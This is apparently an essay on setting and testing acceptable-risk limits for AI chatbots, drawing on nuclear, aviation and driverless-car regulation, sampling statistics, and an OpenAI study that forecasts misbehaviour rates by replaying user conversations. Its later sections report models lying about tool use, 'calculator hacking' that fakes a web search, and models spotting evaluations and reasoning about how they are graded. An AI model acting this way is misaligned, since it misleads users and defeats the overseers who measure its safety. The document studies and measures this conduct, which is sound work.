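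The EU regulation partly reflects Koopman's position. Manufacturers must take account of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles when they set their criteria, which is a harder standard than the average driver. The regulation requires vehicles to obey traffic rules and forbids them to prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside. It also sets rules for particular situations. For instance, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. This is a worst-case requirement for a stated set of situations, and a vehicle must meet it even if its fatality rate is low.

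A chatbot raises the same issue if its health advice is better on average than the websites people would otherwise read, but worse for vulnerable users.

### Weighing benefits and the cost of safety

A comparison with human performance already takes some account of benefits, because the baseline is what would happen without the machine. A 1980 proposal for nuclear power openly made a similar comparison, with coal. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours it generates. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same electricity should cause at most ten delayed cancer deaths, with a goal of fewer than two. It also suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent each early death, even at plants that already met the limits.

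Many regulators combine a fixed limit with this kind of weighing. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under the usual framework, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this standard vague and say that it can discourage innovation.

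American nuclear regulators are moving away from their own version, "as low as reasonably achievable". The final text of Part 53 does not use the term, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the term from its radiation protection rules too but keeping the exposure limits (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). When only a limit applies, an operator has less reason to reduce a risk that is already below it, so the choice of limit matters more.

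Benefits are harder to estimate for AI than for electricity. Maritime regulators used data from aviation to work out how much benefit society should receive for each expected death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Revenue would also count almost none of the benefit to people who use a chatbot for free.

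### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

A risk threshold for an advanced AI system would set the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that raises the chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points a year. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

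One argument for setting thresholds on risk rather than capability is that capability is only a proxy for harm. A model that could help make a toxin is much less dangerous if few people want to make one, or if those people cannot get access to the model. Capability thresholds set without estimates of risk may also be far stricter for one hazard than for another. A company that commits to a risk limit in advance has less room to decide, after seeing a high estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A risk limit also leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a list of required measures might soon be out of date.

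The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers know little about how many malicious users there are or how capable they are. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into steps, from forming the idea to releasing the agent, and asking different experts about each. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but the errors can multiply. If an attack has five steps and each estimate is three times too low, the combined probability is 243 times too low.

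A strict threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which it can easily do through its choice of baseline. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, and each measures the risk its model adds to a world that already has the other four. Each could report that its model adds almost no risk, even if the five together add a great deal.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without more safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. Risk thresholds would inform these decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. Koessler and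 colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the acceptable level of risk, since most of the people at risk are outside the company.

This division of labour is sensible, but it still relies on an uncertain estimate. A company that picks a capability threshold has already made some judgement about how likely harm is above and below it. If the company doesn't write that judgement down, outsiders cannot check it.

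### Numbers in current AI rules

Several documents from 2025 put a number on the severity of harm but give no maximum probability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and then sets thresholds in terms of capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which leaves the probability to judgement.

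Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers define measurable tiers of risk. The tiers must refer to model capabilities and may include estimates of risk, but the code sets no maximum for these estimates. The EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged acceptable".

Limits on outputs are easier to find. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a criterion that its models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal test. This limits the rate of harmful outputs on a chosen set of questions, but turning it into a probability of harm would require knowing how often people ask such questions and what they do with the answers.

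AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry and academic consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, turns output rates into grades. Its first version tests chatbots on 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and automated graders decide which responses break its rules. Most of the grades compare a system with a reference built from openly available models:

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
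|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very good | less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has an absolute limit, which is fewer than 12 failures in 12,000 responses. The other grades compare a system with other systems, so a "good" system is about as safe as an ordinary one, however safe that is.

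The 0.1% limit is 10,000 times higher than one in ten million, but the two rates can't be compared directly because they apply to different populations. Every AILuminate prompt concerns a hazard, while most real conversations do not. If one real conversation in 10,000 resembled a benchmark prompt and the rest never led to a failure, a failure rate of 0.1% on the benchmark would correspond to one in ten million overall.

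### Dividing a budget

Once someone has chosen a total, they can divide it by hazard, company or product. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, barely more than the old total. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other danger would have failed under the old rules but could pass under the new one. Separate limits prevent one hazard from taking up the whole total, while a combined limit lets engineers reduce risk where it is cheapest. The NRC's advisers supported a compromise, in which no single issue should account for more than about 10% of an objective.

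Here is how such a division might work for chatbots. Suppose a billion people use them, and regulators apply the common limit of one in a million per person per year, which gives a total of 1,000 expected deaths. The rest of the numbers are equally hypothetical:

| Share of the budget | Assumption | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots | one in a million for each of a billion people | 1,000 |
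| Help with serious violence | 10% of the total | 100 |
| One developer | 40% of that | 40 |
| One of its models | half of the developer's share | 20 |

The other 90% of the total would cover hazards such as bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, with some reserved for dangers nobody has thought of.

To turn the model's share into a rate, let $B$ be its budget of 20 deaths, $n$ its number of conversations a year, and $d$ the average number of extra deaths caused by each conversation with a harmful response. The permitted rate is

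$$r = \frac{B}{n\,d}.$$

If the model has 500 million conversations a day, $n$ is about 183 billion. If one harmful response in 1,000 leads to an extra death, $d$ is 0.001. The model can then produce at most 20,000 harmful responses a year, or about one in every 9.1 million conversations.

That is close to the one in ten million used earlier, but only because the assumptions were chosen to make it so. Changing them one at a time shows how little the agreement means:

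| Assumption | Range | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk allowed per person | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million to 1 in 910,000 |
| Share for serious violence | 5% to 20% | 1 in 18 million to 1 in 4.6 million |
| Conversations a day | 1 billion to 250 million | 1 in 18 million to 1 in 4.6 million |
| Extra deaths per harmful response | 1 in 100 to 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million to 1 in 9,100 |

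The last assumption changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, far more than any of the others. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how many people would act on the response and how many of them would have managed without it. The risk allowed per person has the second-largest effect, and it has to be chosen because research can't determine it.

How the budget is split between companies may not affect the permitted rate. In the example, the model receives 20% of the budget for violence. If it also handles 20% of all chatbot conversations, and the other models' budgets are likewise proportional to their traffic, every model gets the same permitted rate. If the budget were instead divided equally among ten developers, at 10 deaths each, the large developer would have to be twice as safe per conversation. A small developer with 1% of the traffic could have ten times the failure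 rate of the original example. That might help new companies compete, but their users would bear more risk.

The average $d$ also does not show how large individual disasters could be. It is 0.001 if one harmful response in 1,000 leads to a single death, and also if one in a billion leads to a million deaths. The budget would allow the model 20,000 failures a year in either case, but in the second case those failures would carry a one-in-50,000 chance per year of killing a million people.

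Some regulators count large accidents more heavily. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills $10N$ people is a probability of $10^{-5}/N^2$ per year, so an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times less likely. The formula was designed for far smaller accidents, but if it were extended to a million deaths, the limit would be $10^{-15}$ per year. The model in the second case would exceed that limit by a factor of 20 billion, even though it exactly meets its budget of 20 expected deaths.

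## What can be shown by testing a finite sample

The most direct way to show that a system meets a limit is to run it on many typical conversations and count the failures. Suppose a developer draws $n$ conversations independently from the deployment distribution and a perfect grader finds no failures. If the true rate were $r$, the chance of a clean result would be $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound $U$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

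$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, a limit of one in ten million requires 30 million clean tests, the figure given earlier, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes the reliability of the test. A system that exceeds the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, but that protection weakens if a developer can keep testing systems until one passes. If 14 candidate systems all have rates just above the limit, there is about a 51% chance that at least one passes.

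A zero-failure test can also reject systems that meet the limit. If the limit is one failure per million conversations and the test covers three million, a system that fails at half the permitted rate passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit.

### When some tests fail

If a test finds $k$ failures, the exact upper bound is the rate at which a result of $k$ or fewer would have a 5% chance:

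$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. With $k = 0$ it reduces to the formula above. Each failure increases the number of conversations needed to show that a rate is below one in a million:

| Failures found | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
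| 3 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

For example, three failures in ten million conversations give a measured rate of one in 3.3 million and an upper bound of about one in 1.3 million. The system meets a limit of one in a million but has not been shown to meet one in two million.

A larger test that tolerates some failures passes good systems more often. If the developer runs 17 million conversations and allows up to ten failures, a system that fails at half the permitted rate passes about 76% of the time. The developer must choose the sample size in advance, because checking the bound after every batch and stopping as soon as it looks good enough will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

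### Repeated users and templates

These formulas assume independent trials. Test conversations often come in groups, such as many variations on one template or many sessions with one paid tester, and members of a group tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has $m$ conversations and the correlation between two outcomes in the same group is $\rho$, the usual estimate of the effective sample size is

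$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A test might consist of three million clean conversations, 30 from each of 100,000 templates. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 770,000 independent conversations, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to 3.9 in a million. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 194,000, and the bound is 15.5 in a million.

The formula is only approximate for a test without failures, and such a test gives no information about $\rho$. A developer can avoid guessing $\rho$ by counting each template as one trial. If the templates are a random sample, the bound is then 3/100,000, or one in 33,000, and it holds for any value of $\rho$.

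Angell and colleagues took 10,000 responses to each of 313 queries, or 3.13 million per model. Even if the queries had been a random sample and every response had been harmless, the test would only have shown that the average rate of harmful responses across such queries was below about 1%.

### Mistakes by the grader

A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 cannot directly measure a failure rate of one in a million. In a million conversations, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most one real failure.

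In principle, the developer can correct for this. Let $f$ be the share of harmless conversations that the grader flags, and $s$ the share of real failures that it catches. The flagged share $p$ is then $sr + f(1-r)$, so

$$r = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

The correction works well when failures are common. If the grader flags 5% of conversations, with $f$ at 0.1% and $s$ at 90%, the true rate is about 5.5%.

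When failures are rare, random variation in the number of false alarms can hide them. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one in a thousand safe conversations. Ten million conversations would then include about ten real failures and produce about 10,000 false alarms, and the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 between samples. Even if the system never failed and the grader missed nothing, it would take about 2.7 billion conversations to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, compared with three million if the grader raised no false alarms.

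That calculation also assumes the developer knows $f$ exactly. If the true value is 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate is off by one in 100,000, ten times the limit. A value of $f$ measured on one set of conversations can easily be wrong by that much for another.

A better approach is to have people review every conversation the grader flags, about 3,000 out of three million. But if the reviewers wrongly confirm one flag in 1,000, they will add about three false failures, enough to raise the upper bound to 2.6 in a million. The few confirmed cases therefore need very careful checking.

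Human review of flagged conversations does not find the failures that the grader misses. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the developer needs 3.75 million conversations instead of three million. This adjustment requires a good estimate of $s$, the share of failures the grader catches, which is hard to get because the grader may be worst at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of failure. Reviewers could also check a sample of unflagged conversations, but finding no failures in 3,000 of them would only show that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged conversations contains a failure.

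### The case against testing for very high reliability

The rule of three also limits what testing can show about flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. It calculates that a test would have to run for 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

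They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

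The argument uses only the software's inputs and outputs. It assumes that every input has the same probability of failure and that trials are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that a failure probability that changed over time would require even more testing.

Another assumption, that testing takes about as long as real use, matters more for chatbots. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Testing at that speed would save no time for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. But a chatbot developer can run many conversations at once, and a service with a billion conversations a day handles 30 million in 43 minutes. At a limit of one in ten million, the main difficulties are grading the conversations and making sure that they resemble future use. Sample size becomes a serious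 obstacle again for a failure that happens once a year across the whole service, because ruling it out would take three years of traffic, so developers have to extrapolate.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is

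$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

which is about one half when $m = n$. Three million clean conversations would therefore give only an even chance that the next three million will be clean. In a separate paper, Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

One reply is that engineers rarely start from such ignorance. Suppose reviewers have studied a system's design and the record of earlier versions, and are 90% confident that its failure rate is at most one in ten million. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% of their belief lies just above the limit of one in a million, where it is hardest to rule out. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the system breaks the limit is at most

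$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-n/10^6}}{0.1\,e^{-n/10^6} + 0.9\,e^{-n/10^7}}.$$

This falls to 5% after about 830,000 tests, far fewer than three million. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed this approach under the name conservative Bayesian inference.

The saving depends heavily on the reviewers' initial confidence. At 50% they would need 3.3 million tests, slightly more than the rule of three requires, and at 95% they would need none. Much of the proof therefore depends on the evidence for that initial confidence. Earlier versions of a language model provide weaker evidence about a new one if its training or abilities have changed a lot.

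The pessimism also applies more to some systems than to others. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to always be practical.

### What driverless cars have shown

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same mathematics to automated vehicles. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

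Measuring the death rate would take much longer. The margin of error on a count of $x$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would have been enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone, and called for other test methods and regulations that could adapt as evidence arrived.

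Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
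|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

All three reductions are statistically significant. With three crashes observed, the expected number could be as high as 7.8 at 95% confidence, which is still 87% below the human figure. Injury crashes also fell for people outside the cars, by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so there is no sign of the transfer of risk that worries Koopman.

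Choices about the human baseline affect the size of these reductions. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also cites an insurance study that compared its cars with newer human-driven ones, from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims, so old cars in the baseline cannot explain most of the advantage.

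*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large reduction in crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. IIHS had to judge which incidents were serious enough to count, as a grader would. Across all companies, it kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. It could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.

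Waymo has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it does not report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles and would have a 5.2% chance of causing none. Even if Waymo had caused no deaths over that distance, the result would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

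Results are also less certain for categories with fewer crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes involving serious injury or death, which its table shows as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but that difference is not statistically significant.

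The record covers a limited range of driving. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have not driven enough on them. Its cities get little snow, and outside analysts told Quartz (2026) that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The baseline is the average local driver because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The figures combine all of Waymo's software versions, so they cannot be used to show that the latest one is as safe as its predecessors.

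Almost none of this evidence existed when the service began. According to IIHS, Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited operation in Austin in 2024. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. A million miles was too short a distance to show anything about serious injuries, because human drivers in Waymo's current comparison have only 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

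The short distance also limited the possible harm, since a fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have had about two such crashes. The company had to justify those first miles with other evidence, such as simulations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

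### A certain lower bound for one prompt

Random sampling reveals little about a one-in-a-million failure without millions of samples. Mahdi Nazeri and colleagues, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for such failures directly. Their method takes a single prompt and calculates a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Given the grader's labels, the bound is certain and needs no confidence level.

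A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The algorithm explores this tree gradually. When the grader labels a partial answer harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total never exceeds the true probability of harm, even when much of the tree is unexplored.

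To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and calculate the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. The search favours likely branches whose activity points in the harmful direction. If this direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search found harmful answers with a combined probability of up to $5.95 \times 10^{-7}$, depending on the sampling settings. For a question about robbing a bank, the highest lower bound was $1.34 \times 10^{-6}$.

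A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds a limit for that prompt, but not that it stays within one. The paper's upper bounds still come from Clopper–Pearson sampling. For the explosives prompt, the upper bound was 0.049 at the settings that gave the highest lower bound, or about 80,000 times that lower bound. Tree search is much less useful for upper bounds because a harmless partial answer can still turn harmful, so the search would have to follow nearly all of the probability through to complete answers.

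The quality of the labels also matters. Several of the experiments graded answers with simple word lists. When the prompt asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the grader counted any answer that named one of three packages. One of these was a general networking tool, which the model offered along with a warning that hacking is illegal.

Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work, so their method does not yet bound a population rate.

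## Forecasting ordinary failure rates by replaying real conversations

The sampling formulas require test conversations that resemble future use, but before release nobody has used the new model. The closest substitute is recent traffic from the model it will replace. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses that traffic to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave, and checks the forecasts against what happened after release.

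### How a simulated deployment works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each message, they delete everything after it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real service as they can make it.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, then freeze the grading instructions for every category. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the graders flag for it. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

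Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ continues conversations taken from model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate once $X$ is in use. The method uses $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ to forecast $r(5.4)$. The same random sample of conversations is used for every category of misbehaviour, whereas a traditional evaluation needs separate prompts for each.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories covered content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine covered dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search. The study counted each reply as one unit of exposure.

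The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. Among rates of forbidden content that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts.

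The gap is less impressive case by case. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the predicted change was zero, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, though the simulation got all four right. When rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, both methods did little better than chance, with the simulation right in eight of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in nine.

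The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, the results that Williams and colleagues report include these, all per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
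| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than forecasts based on the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories where both were available. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether the simulation was better).

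That score was the negative log-likelihood. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. Errors on common behaviours affect it most, so two categories largely decided the comparison. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead, and without lying about tools it would have been much further behind. A typing error had also flattered the simulation at first, by giving GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it turned a small, statistically insignificant lead into a small deficit.

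Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only three of the other nine. But the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The simulation is more useful as a warning of large shifts. It correctly forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple, which nobody could have predicted from last year's rate.

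The large errors were also all underestimates. GPT-5.4's actual rate was more than twice the forecast in five of the 20 categories, and no forecast was as much as twice the actual rate. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It was 21 times as common as forecast. To use these forecasts as upper bounds, a developer would have had to multiply them by about four to cover 19 of the categories, and by 21 to cover all 20.

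### An unfaithful environment and changed inputs

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations after release. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} \;=\; \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

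The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed inputs, since both of its rates use the same model and environment. The second measures how unfaithful the environment is, since both of its rates use the same model and the same source of conversations.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since corrected this. Calculator hacking also involves a browser, so its rate may be especially sensitive to how well the simulation reproduces the browser.

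This is better than the reverse, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will type. However, changed inputs had a small effect across successive versions of a similar product, and the effect could be much larger for a model with new abilities.

Rates also varied while a single model was in use, and the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

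The method does not yet have much of a track record on later releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in April, called the method "still experimental" and said its biases were sometimes significant. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic was off by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the simulation had changed so much since April that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

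In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. But when OpenAI simulated both models, it found no significant difference between them. Most of the apparent drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. A regulator who compared the two published numbers would wrongly conclude that the new model was more than six times safer on harassment.

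### Finding misbehaviour nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a retrospective check, the automated audit found it in a simulation of that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers concluded that no new kind occurred as often as about once in 35,000 conversations. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new behaviour with at least ten examples, and that there are at most ten new kinds. The first assumption matters more, and one retrospective success is little evidence for it.

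### Tests that models recognise

Replay has another advantage over purpose-built tests, which is that a model is less likely to notice that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is a mixture:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = a\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{real}},$$

where $a$ is the share of cases it recognises, and the other two terms are its failure rates when it believes it is in a test and in real use. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 replies when it thinks a conversation is real, and never when it suspects a test. An evaluation that it recognises 99% of the time would give a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. The error can also go the other way, if a model is careless because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

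To see how recognisable different material is, the researchers gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it:

| Material | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
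| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

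The two columns measure different things. Nearly every AIME problem is recognisable as a test, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about grading while solving one, so its mathematics scores may still be sound. Results from tests for scheming are harder to trust because the model often reasoned about oversight, which is what those tests concern. Simulated traffic had low rates on both measures, close to those in real use, so any effect of the model's suspicion on the forecast should be similar to its effect after release.

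### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because the result of each tool call depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Rebuilding that state exactly is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm researchers want to forecast.

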